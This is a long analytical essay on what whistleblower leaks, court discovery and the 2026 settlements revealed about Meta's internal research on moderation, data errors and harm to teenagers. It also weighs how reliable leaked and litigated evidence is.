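Facebook said it used cross-check to prevent mistaken removals. The company told its Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, which would mean a million mistakes a day even at 99% accuracy. A second look makes sense where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as wrongly removing a newspaper's report during an election. Leaving the post up during the review is harder to justify, as is choosing the protected users for commercial reasons.

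Facebook created and funds the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently. In 2021 the Board ruled on Donald Trump's suspension, a case in which cross-check was a central issue. Facebook had told the Board that the programme applied to a small number of decisions, but almost any programme would seem small next to 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board later accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

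After the *Journal*'s article, Facebook asked the Oversight Board for advice on how to run cross-check, and published the request as *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Meta, 2021). In its December 2022 opinion, the Board concluded that the programme seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to advance human rights, which Meta had said was its aim. There were clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but the route into the programme was less clear for journalists and civil society groups.

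Meta told the Board that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Posts often get most of their attention early, so much of the harm could happen before Meta removed them. The programme took on more posts than its reviewers could handle, which created a backlog. In May and June 2022, around a third of the content in the system could not be appealed to the Board.

The Board also asked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than ordinary moderation, and Meta gave it no information showing that it tracked this. Meta may therefore not have known whether the programme achieved its main purpose. The Board could ask Meta directly, but someone reading leaked documents would have had difficulty establishing whether Meta tracked accuracy, because the whistleblower might not have copied a relevant study.

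The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide the most serious violations during review, publish figures on the programme and publicly mark some of the protected accounts, such as those of political candidates and business partners. Meta said its changes would make the system more effective, accountable and equitable. In April 2024 it renamed the list-based part of cross-check "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review", according to Meta's page on the case.

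Without inside help, outsiders could have collected examples of celebrities' posts that broke the rules and stayed up for days. They could not have told whether each post stayed up because of a deliberate exemption, a slow decision or a mistake, and they could not have counted the people on the lists.

### The report Facebook held back

On 18 August 2021 Facebook published its first report on the most widely viewed content in American users' feeds, covering April to June. The top items were mostly harmless, such as recipes and cute animals. Two days later, The New York Times' *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* revealed that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March but withheld it.

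The most viewed link in the shelved report was a news article headlined "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". Nearly 54 million American accounts had seen it. The 19th most popular page belonged to the Epoch Times, a newspaper that had promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. The page had 81.4 million viewers, just behind Fox News.

Facebook released the report the day after the story appeared. Stone said the company had held it back because there were "key fixes to the system we wanted to make", and admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Internal emails seen by the *Times* described executives debating whether the report would cause a public relations problem. Both accounts may be true, but the emails make it hard to believe the fixes were the only reason.

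The report was less damaging than Facebook's decision to hide it. The article about the doctor was accurate and stated that no link with the vaccine had been found, and most of the other top links had nothing to do with politics. Still, several of the pages that spread the article regularly posted anti-vaccination material, and even an accurate article can mislead readers. By starting the series one quarter later, Facebook made its first published list look more innocent than the one it had hidden.

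Outsiders already knew the article was popular. NPR recalled in *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (Michigan Public, 2021) that in March 2021 it had used data from the media intelligence company NewsWhip and found that the article was the top story about someone dying after a vaccination. NPR could not have known how many people had seen the link on Facebook, or that executives had shelved a report about it.

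The results in the reports Facebook did publish also depended on the measure it chose. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) describes a test using data from a panel of users who shared their feeds with the news site. When its journalists ranked websites as Facebook did, by the number of different people who had seen a link to them, they got a top 20 similar to Facebook's. When they instead counted every appearance in a feed, many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

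The two rankings differ because some sites reach a few people again and again. If a recipe site appears once in the feeds of 50 people and a partisan site appears 20 times in the feeds of 10 people, the recipe site ranks first by viewers, 50 to 10, but second by appearances, 50 to 200. Facebook's method was a fair way to measure what the largest number of people had seen, but it was unsuited to showing what filled the feeds of heavy news readers. The Markup established this from outside with a sample far smaller than Facebook's 220 million US users.

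### The dataset that left out half the users

The published report also helped expose an error in the data Facebook had given to academics. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the report with the Social Science One dataset and found they did not match, as Feinberg reported in the *Independent*. Giglietto told Facebook, which apologised to the researchers on a call on 10 September 2021.

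Facebook had said that the dataset covered all US users, but it included only about half of them, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Those left out had not engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to work out their political leanings. They were probably less polarised than the rest, so the error was especially serious for research on politics and misinformation. The company called it a technical error and said that data from other countries was unaffected.

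Gary King, co-chair of Social Science One, told *The Washington Post* that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers had relied on it since February 2020 (*Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists*, 2021). He expected the error to matter a great deal for some papers and hardly at all for others.

One affected paper, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021), was only two weeks old. It had found that older and more conservative users were more likely to see potential misinformation. The researchers added a notice that their results described only the half of US users with a political score, and said they planned to repeat the analysis on corrected data. The pattern may also hold for the other half, but the researchers could not establish that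 from their original data.

Another team was able to repeat its analysis. In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (July 2021), Allen, Mobius and colleagues had criticised a different feature of the dataset. To protect privacy, Facebook included only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset, compared with 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in a representative panel run by Nielsen. The researchers thought the sharing threshold was responsible, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links with the same number of views. But when they applied the threshold to the Nielsen data, the share rose only to 7%.

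The missing users explained the remaining difference. *Addendum* (Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports that fake news made up 7% of clicks in the corrected dataset, exactly as the researchers' method had predicted. If the two halves of the population clicked on about the same number of links, fake news made up about 4% of clicks among the users Facebook had left out. The paper's main conclusion still held, although the dataset now overstated fake news threefold instead of fourfold. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company removed these users to protect itself.

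Outsiders therefore found this error without a whistleblower, but it took them about 18 months. Allen and colleagues already had a possible sign of it in the unexplained gap between 10% and 7%, but other differences between the datasets, such as phone and desktop use, could also have caused that gap. Giglietto needed a second set of figures from Facebook to make the comparison. If the company had published its first popularity report in the spring, someone might have noticed the problem months earlier. Cody Buntain, another researcher in the consortium, told the *Post* that richer data would have let academics find the error sooner through routine checks.

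Bailey and colleagues could use the data only on Facebook's servers and did not keep a copy, so when the company updated the dataset, they could not verify exactly what had changed.

Facebook's data on how political ads were targeted also had errors. The version released in February 2021 wrongly recorded the use of a custom audience, a specific group of people selected by the advertiser, for up to 12% of ads. Information could be missing for up to 15% because the advertiser had later deleted the audience. Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* explains both problems and how to work around them in a corrected version from May 2022. Outsiders would have struggled to find these errors, since usually only Meta and the advertiser knew which audience an ad had used.

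Researchers may also later be unable to recheck data they have already used. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, holds Facebook data on participants in its 2020 social media study. According to the ANES (2023) codebook, the agreement permitting use of the data expires no later than January 2031, and the data may then be removed.

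## What lawsuits added to the leaks

A court can force a company to hand over documents that no whistleblower copied. Most US states and thousands of individuals and school districts have sued Meta over harm to young users, and their lawyers have obtained internal research, staff messages and sworn testimony that Haugen never had. These documents are a second sample of the company's files, chosen by different people for a different purpose, so comparing them with Haugen's documents gives some idea of how representative her selection was.

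### How a company's documents become public

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other the relevant documents the other requests. In a large case, the lawyers usually negotiate whose files the company will search and which search terms it will use. The company then hands over copies, normally under a court order that keeps them confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers read far more than they can disclose. They can also question employees under oath before trial, in sessions called depositions.

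The public usually sees a document only if one side attaches it to a filing or shows it in court. Even then, the company can ask the judge to seal all or part of it. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the main federal case, called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous" in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. If a judge refuses the request or later unseals the document, it becomes public, sometimes years after the lawyers first read it.

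Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential messages with its lawyers, even from the other side in a lawsuit, if their purpose is legal advice. The company lists what it has withheld, and the other side can ask the judge to check whether the privilege applies.

Lawyers can also use discovery to answer questions that a leak leaves open. A photograph of a memo on a screen seldom shows who read it. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports that a magistrate judge ordered Meta in the summer of 2026 to produce records of who had viewed and worked on dozens of trial exhibits. Haugen's lawyers had redacted the names of junior researchers, so reporters in 2021 could not call them, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could question such researchers under oath. One who had worked on the 2019 survey of about 2,500 teenagers testified that it was meant to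 be a cross-section of Instagram's users, representative "to the best of our ability".

### The filings of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 Tennessee's attorney general posted 99 exhibits from the state's lawsuit against Meta, so people could see the evidence without relying on a lawyer's summary. Court filings that month also included Instagram's slides on BEEF, its survey of bad experiences, so readers could compare them with Béjar's account.

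The school districts' brief that revealed Project Mercury, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), contains many more findings than the leaks but much less of the underlying evidence. It is over 200 pages long and also covers TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, about which Haugen had no documents. POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* (2025) noted that documents cited in the filing remained sealed, and that most of those available were incomplete. Some were snippets of longer conversations, and others had details redacted, such as who had sent a message.

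The first few pages on what Meta knew about harm describe about a dozen internal studies, roughly nine of which had not featured in the coverage of Haugen's documents. The largest group concerns "problematic use", Meta's term for what outsiders often call addiction. To count as a problematic user, someone had to report a lack of control over their Facebook use, or guilt about it, and also harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. They had to report both problems "very often" or "all the time".

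In 2018 Facebook surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to a month of data on their behaviour. It classified 3.1% as having a severe problem and 55% as having a mild one. According to the lawyers, staff sent these results to Zuckerberg and to Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. Facebook later published research that gave 3.1% "as an upper bound" on problematic use in the United States, a claim the lawyers call false.

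It was defensible to leave mild problems out of the headline figure, because a category that includes over half of all users is too broad to be much use. But 3.1% should not have been called an upper bound, because staff had a broader count that readers of the published research had no way of knowing about.

A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%. That was about four times the estimate from a year earlier, but the two can't be compared directly because the researchers had rewritten the questions and included more countries. Another 11% of people reported frequent harm to their lives but only "sometimes" lacked control. Counting them would raise the total to 23.5%, so a modest change in the definition nearly doubles the result.

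Meta itself never disclosed this study, as the lawyers say, but the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the figure of one in eight users in November 2021, using Haugen's documents. The brief added, among other things, details of how the research developed and who received it.

Other studies in the brief are weaker than they sound. In one, 24 people interviewed about their compulsive use of Facebook compared it to drinking and described losing track of time. The researcher had recruited only problematic users, so the interviews have the same limitation as the 2019 focus groups. In a survey of 1,000 teenagers, 23% said they wasted too much time on Instagram and 19% said they missed out on life because of it often or very often. Many teenagers might say the same about television or video games, and the lawyers quote no comparison.

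In May and October 2019, Instagram also surveyed 30,000 users about negative experiences. Teenagers had significantly more of them than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas. The survey is useful because it came two years before BEEF and compares teenagers with adults. The lawyers do not give the results for the other seven areas.

### Reading a study through a lawyer's quotation

In 2017 a data science intern wrote an internal note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The intern's team surveyed 1,300 users and used their answers to build a statistical model estimating how many people the company could call addicted. The lawyers quote the result as "we could call addicted…nearly 200k people".

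Facebook had about two billion monthly users that year. If the estimate covered all of them, 200,000 people would be a reassuring 0.01%, but if it covered one small country or one age group, the share could be alarming. The intern may well have named the group in the words the lawyers cut from the middle of the sentence. Whatever the quality of the intern's report, the quotation alone is nearly useless as a measure of addiction.

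The most widely repeated line in the brief comes from a chat between two employees, in which a user-experience researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". The Markup (*We're basically pushers*, 2026) and other outlets put the second phrase in their headlines. The chat contains no measurements, but it is good evidence that some of the staff closest to the research were worried. The survey of 42,000 people is much better evidence about users.

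The lawyers' case is stronger when they compare the company's public statements with its files. In 2020, the Senate asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. Facebook answered "No" that December. The lawyers contrast this answer with a 2017 list of known negative effects, the 2019 research in which teenagers blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, and the Mercury pilot.

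The senators had asked whether Facebook was *able* to determine a correlation. The company had already linked survey answers to usage records for tens of thousands of people, so it had the means to look for one, even if it had not done so for teenage girls. None of these documents reports the correlation itself. The pilot is not known to have included teenagers, and the 2019 statement came from focus groups. Outsiders could not have shown that Facebook had this ability without internal documents.

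### Was Haugen's selection representative?

Biologists have a standard way to estimate a population they can't count in full, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and see how many are marked. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much research Haugen did not copy. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* counted 19 internal studies on health in her disclosures. Of the dozen or so studies in the opening pages of the lawyers' account, about three were already known from her documents. If both samples were random, she copied about a quarter of the relevant studies, and there were about 19 × 12 ÷ 3 = 76 in all. The estimate would be 114 with two overlapping studies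 and 57 with four.

The samples were not random or independent. Former employees who took documents were crucial to the states' cases, according to Hughes (2026), in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*. Lawyers who had read the leak knew which studies and teams to ask about, which would make the overlap larger and the estimate too low. But lawyers writing a brief also have a reason to feature studies that the judge has not read about in the newspapers, which would make the estimate too high. The figure of 76 is too unreliable to take seriously, but it is fairly likely that Haugen copied less than half of the company's research on health.

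The best public list is the catalogue of 31 leaked or litigated studies that Haidt and Rausch released in January 2026. According to After Babel, they published it alongside a review paper that treats the safety of social media as a mock civil case. The catalogue is a convenient index, but it contains only what Haugen and the lawyers disclosed, so it cannot correct for their choices. Its compilers were also building a case against the platforms.

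Like the leaked studies, most of those that came out in court found that a sizeable minority of users reported harm. This is some evidence that Haugen did not pick a few unusual results. It is weak evidence on whether the company's research was mostly negative, because both she and the lawyers were looking for signs of harm. They could have ended up with the same samples even if ten studies found harm and fifty found none.

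Only Meta has the full set of its internal research, and it has had strong reasons to disclose any large, well-designed study that found its products harmless. In his opening statement at the states' trial, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). That argument mainly defends the company's conduct, and it could hold even if the internal research found harm. Still, a company might keep even a favourable study out of court, because relying on it would make it harder to dismiss unfavourable studies that used the same methods.

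The two samples differ most in subject. Haugen's documents covered much more than teenagers, including elections and ethnic violence abroad, while the lawsuits concentrate on compulsive use, sleep and features such as notifications. A likely reason is Section 230, a US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. To get around it, lawyers have to show that the product's design or the lack of a warning caused the harm, so a study of addiction is much more useful to them than one of hate speech in Ethiopia. A reader who knew only the court documents would think that Meta's researchers studied little besides teenagers and screen time.

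Discovery does cover a longer period. Haugen left in May 2021, while the states' lawyers could show jurors an internal chat from July 2023.

### Four trials

In February 2026, jurors in Los Angeles began seeing many of Meta's internal documents in a case about whether companies had designed social media to be addictive. *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Meta executive, called the company a "black box" in his testimony. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March.

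New Mexico had sued Meta in state court. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Penalties from an earlier jury verdict brought the total to nearly $1 billion.

Tennessee's trial opened on 27 July. The state's attorney general told jurors that employees had learned of harms through a "systematic research program" but that the public warning "never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). A month later, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wanted to increase teenagers' "sessions", the number of times they opened the app, rather than the time they spent in it (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). The scientist admitted that time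 spent had been rising too.

This testimony was presumably meant to reassure the jury, but Meta's own researchers, cited in the school districts' brief, list "frequent checking" among the behaviours associated with problematic use. The association does not prove that more sessions cause more compulsion, but it suggests that a target for sessions is not obviously safer than a target for hours.

The largest trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in August. Meta had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the states' claims without a jury, and she refused. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first in a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth. Béjar, an early witness, testified that Zuckerberg had not told the truth when he denied, after Haugen's disclosures, that the company put profits over safety.

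The states' lawyers also used documents to show what Meta had done about its findings. MLex (2026) quotes one in which staff said the company relied mainly on safety tools that users had to switch on themselves, and that this had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Project Daisy had also ended as an optional setting of this kind. When the judge asked a Meta director whether the adoption rate of Instagram's safety tools was at its highest ever, the director did not know.

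Another witness, the former Meta data scientist George Volichenko, testified that the company's well-being team existed partly to shield it from lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). If so, the team had little reason to exaggerate harm, which makes its unfavourable findings more credible. It might also have avoided some questions, leaving no studies of them for legal discovery to uncover.

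### What the settlement opens up

The Oakland trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed on 26 August to pay up to about $17 billion and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. The judge approved the deal the same day for the 29 states before her, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement. A separate agreement in Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

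About $5 billion of the $17 billion depends on whether Meta's rivals accept comparable obligations. On the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the Oakland jury never decided whether the company had deceived anyone.

The settlement also stopped the trial before much of the evidence had come out. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, told Jackson that settling was clearly in Meta's interest because the company faced "the risk of more damaging internal evidence becoming public" and of Zuckerberg taking the stand. She would have preferred the trial to continue. The states' lawyers had a duty to get the best result for their states, and publishing Meta's research was a by-product.

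Under the deal, teenagers get a combined daily limit of two hours on the two apps, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and hidden like counts by default. Facebook's researchers had tentatively recommended something close to this default on like counts for Instagram in 2020. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor has access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, except privileged material. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general, and the public gets summaries. Most of the obligations last ten years.

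Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, criticized the Meta settlement in a discussion the day after the announcement, published by Hendrix (2026) in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*. He called the deal a Trojan horse for industry self-regulation, with "no real disclosure of harm" and no monitoring of internal data "that I can see". He added that he had only had an hour to look at the document, which is about 130 pages long.

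Lawrence seems to have been too pessimistic about monitoring. The auditor's access to data and records is a form of monitoring, which the states call "expansive access to information and resources" in the announcement quoted by OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). In *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, Swift (2026) found that Meta whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key but imperfect part of the settlement, and that New Mexico had not been able to get comparable enforcement in its own case.

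His point about disclosure is much stronger. The auditor checks whether Meta does what it promised, and can confirm that the app locks at midnight without asking whether teenagers sleep better. If Meta studies the lock and finds that it has no effect, the auditor may come across the result, but a compliance summary need not mention it. Outside academics gain no access to the data, so they would have to study the changes with their own surveys. This is easier because the dates and details of the changes are public.

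OPB reports that the deal also bars Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, a less prominent term that could matter more for research. If Meta publicly praised a feature while its own tests showed it failed, the states could take the company back to court. That gives Meta a reason to be careful about its claims, but also a reason not to run the tests.

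Some discovery continued after the settlement. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts were still going on.

### The documents Meta had called privileged

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had been unhappy with Meta's claims of privilege for some time. Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that during the Oakland trial she called the company's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the legal standard. She raised the subject again at the settlement hearing. In September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and gave the example of Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use when they log withheld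 documents.

On 23 October, documents that Meta had tried to keep out of the case became public without redactions. They show that staff set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt and to "turn against" him, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The documents also show that Meta rejected internal proposals to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Staff discussed a "whisper strategy" against Haidt, according to a *Guardian* report reposted as Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026).

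The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, a co-author of the paper on industry influence discussed earlier, argued in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026) that Meta had copied lawyers into risky correspondence so that it could claim privilege. If Meta did this habitually, the messages it withheld in discovery would most likely be those that employees already recognised as damaging, while it would still hand over ordinary survey slides. The settlement's auditor cannot see privileged material either.

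Some readers took the October documents as proof that Haidt's academic critics were working for Meta. Candice Odgers, the psychologist whose objections to the teen surveys are described earlier, responded that she had "never been approached by Meta" to shape her public statements on the research. She had made much the same criticisms to NPR in 2021, three years before Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to her in the meeting notes.

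In the notes, an executive hopes the company can "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", probably meaning Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician who often writes about weak research. Gelman said that nobody at Facebook or Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt. The notes are therefore good evidence of what the executives wanted, but not of what they did, and nobody has yet shown that any academic acted on the plan. The notes also have no bearing on whether Haidt is right. Heer thought Haidt's research could have real weaknesses regardless of Meta's plan, and worried that publicity about the plan would make those weaknesses harder to discuss.

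## What leaks can prove and what they did to internal research

A leaked document is good evidence that someone at the company had a finding by a certain date, and sometimes of what the company then decided. It is much weaker evidence that the finding is true. The 2021 leak seems to have changed Meta's internal research. Former staff say the company reacted by limiting what its researchers could ask, write down and share.

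### Having a finding and being right

Jason Sattizahn, who has a PhD in neuroscience, researched user safety at the company from 2018 to 2024. He first worked on Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), this research found that in one month, 9% of Marketplace users reported at least one negative experience and 0.2% reported stolen goods. With about a billion shoppers, that would be two million people reporting stolen goods. He told senators that Facebook had falsely told Congress it could not estimate stolen goods on Marketplace.

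His study could disprove a statement by Facebook that it could not make an estimate, even if the 0.2% figure is badly wrong. If Facebook already had an estimate at the time, either the statement was dishonest or the person who made it did not know about the study. To decide which, an investigator needs to know when the study was done and who had seen it.

The testimony gives far too little information to judge how dangerous Marketplace is. It does not include the sample size or the wording of the questions. It lists six problems: scams or counterfeits, harassment, drugs or alcohol, stolen goods, threats or assaults, and inappropriate images. Together they add up to 2% of users, so at least seven in nine of the people who had a negative experience must have had some other kind, which could have been as mild as a buyer not turning up.

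Leaked opinions have the same limitation. In September 2026 a Meta vice president told a New Mexico jury that some internal criticisms of the company's data handling came from a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*. The critics were Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, and Gibson Dunn, a law firm working on an investigation with the company. The vice president had an obvious reason to say this, but may have been right. The junior employees who wrote many of the posts Haugen copied could also have misunderstood the company's systems if Sandberg could.

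Leaked records of decisions are more reliable. The April 2020 memo on Zuckerberg's reluctance to change how the feed treated reshares is one person's account of a conversation, but no statistical flaw could undermine it. This is partly why leaks have been more useful in court than in science. A court deciding whether a company deceived people has to establish what its managers knew and said.

### Limits of leaked research

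A whistleblower who looks for evidence of harm can find a pattern where none exists. Suppose a company runs 200 studies of a feature that has no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. About ten will show an effect by chance, and about five of those will suggest harm. If a whistleblower copies those five in good faith, outsiders will see five consistent results but not the other 195. Selection like this could easily explain a single surprising experiment, but it probably doesn't explain the Instagram surveys, which had large samples and roughly matched later outside polls.

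The company's own publications have the opposite bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers in which Meta's researchers found that Facebook helps people grieve, improves longevity, reduces inequality and gets people to vote. They know of no published Facebook research on a failed attempt to reduce hate speech. Someone who reads both the leaks and the journals will therefore see the worst and best results but few in between. People who compile leaked studies can also add their own bias, as Haidt and Rausch acknowledge by calling their work the case for the prosecution.

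Readers may not realise when a leaked document leaves out its methods. The title of the "one in three teen girls" slide, for example, left out the condition needed to interpret the number.

Readers of leaked documents can also struggle to tell a draft from a conclusion. The list of Haugen's documents that Cameron and colleagues published mixes finished research with proposals, launch notices, staff posts and at least one plan labelled "WIP" (work in progress). It includes parts 2, 4 and 5 of a series reviewing the "meaningful social interactions" measure, but not parts 1 and 3. One entry reads "Instagram Causes Eating Disorders". It is unclear from the list whether Facebook's researchers or the journalists chose those words, and a survey could not establish that claim.

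Leaks seldom include the data behind a result, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the analysis. Béjar could get a corrected figure from the BEEF survey because he had worked at the company, but an outsider with only the slide could at best have made a rough estimate. Even the raw data might not have been enough. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn recalls repeatedly having to find out who owned a dataset, where it came from and whether it contained what it was supposed to.

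Leaked documents also go out of date. Someone who copied Facebook's files on angry reactions in 2019 would have had an accurate record of a policy that no longer existed a year later. Haugen's collection ends in May 2021, but people still quote it in the present tense.

Redaction removes more of the evidence. Gizmodo's journalists and their advisers, two of them from New York University, withheld private details about users who appeared in Meta's studies. They were also cautious about revealing the company's defences, so the public has less evidence on some of the most serious subjects, such as sex trafficking and voter manipulation.

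Finally, a leak depends on what one person can access and how much that person is willing to risk. *Hidden Harms* (2026), the transcript of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025, includes Senator Chuck Grassley's account of what happened to Sattizahn. In March 2023 Sattizahn was rated as exceeding expectations in his performance review. That October he told his managers that Meta was violating a children's privacy law, and about six months later the company fired him. The order of events suggests retaliation but does not prove it. In 2026 Grassley wrote to Meta about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers, and asked for answers by 5 August.

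### Research at Meta after 2021

Haugen told senators in 2021 that Facebook's researchers were some of the biggest heroes in the company because they boldly asked real questions. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025) reports that six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta changed its rules for studying sensitive topics, including children, politics, gender, race and harassment.

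Much of what outsiders know about the new rules comes from six current and former researchers. In September 2025 they filed a joint disclosure with Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, described in Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025). They supplied sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the hearing. Both had worked on virtual reality (VR), in which people wear a headset and meet as animated figures in a simulated space.

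Sattizahn says Meta locked down internal discussion groups, which made it nearly impossible for safety teams to share data. He calls the new system a "funnel of manipulation". Researchers on sensitive subjects had to send their plans to an assigned lawyer, who could rule out topics, questions or methods. Lawyers could also stop a study while it was running. After a study, they softened the report or removed findings, and the company sometimes had recordings and notes destroyed. He says lawyers edited the results of almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosure.

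Sattizahn also says lawyers told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know what they found. In one of his early VR surveys, 44% of users said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of it was fairly mild, with 39% reporting rudeness, but 14% reported physical sexual advances, presumably from another user's avatar. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his later research. Sattizahn says that when he objected, a company lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

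Removing these questions also made it harder to find out whether safety features worked. If Meta had introduced a better way to block strangers, his team could have counted sexual advances before and after, but could not have measured whether women found the experience less distressing.

*Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) describes similar limits. Savage joined Meta's VR work in 2022 as the first researcher dedicated to studying whether the software was safe for children, eight years after the company bought the headset maker Oculus. She saw and heard about children being bullied and sexually propositioned, but Meta did not let her measure how many children this happened to. A lawyer checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. The checks became so strict that she doubts the reports she published in early 2022 could have been published a year later.

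Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) summarised the documents in a letter to Zuckerberg. Under a "Social Issues Protocol", research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying needed extra review. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might prompt talk of dieting or body image. Body image was the subject of the most famous leaked slide, and such a rule would have prohibited much of the 2021 survey on comparing appearances. However, the account of this rule appears to come from a researcher in the VR division, and the rule may not have applied to Instagram.

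Some of the VR researchers turned to reviews in Meta's app store and found that the company's social app, Horizon, had the most complaints about underage users and sexual violence. On this question, Meta's researchers were partly relying on evidence that anyone outside the company could have read.

Meta denies much of this. It disputes that lawyers could approve or reject studies and says they never edited results. A spokeswoman said that the disclosure was "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and that there was no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Andy Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Sattizahn answers that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of those studies, and that the number means little if lawyers had removed the most important questions.

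Both accounts could be largely true. About 180 studies in under four years is almost one a week, which is hard to reconcile with a company that had stopped studying safety. And since Meta had nobody dedicated to children's safety in VR before 2022, research on that subject probably grew. But a company can run more studies while allowing researchers to ask fewer questions. To judge how restrictive the reviews were, outsiders would need to know how many proposals Meta rejected or changed, and why. The senators asked for this information for research concerning minors. Whistleblowers are more likely to remember and copy the worst cases, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate from their documents.

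Sattizahn and Meta also disagree about a study in Germany. Sattizahn says his team learned that adults had asked children in VR for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta ordered it to erase the evidence. Meta says privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replies that the researchers had interviewed a mother, with her consent, and had recorded nothing that could identify the child. If that is accurate, Meta's explanation is weak. But nobody can check what the evidence contained if Meta erased it.

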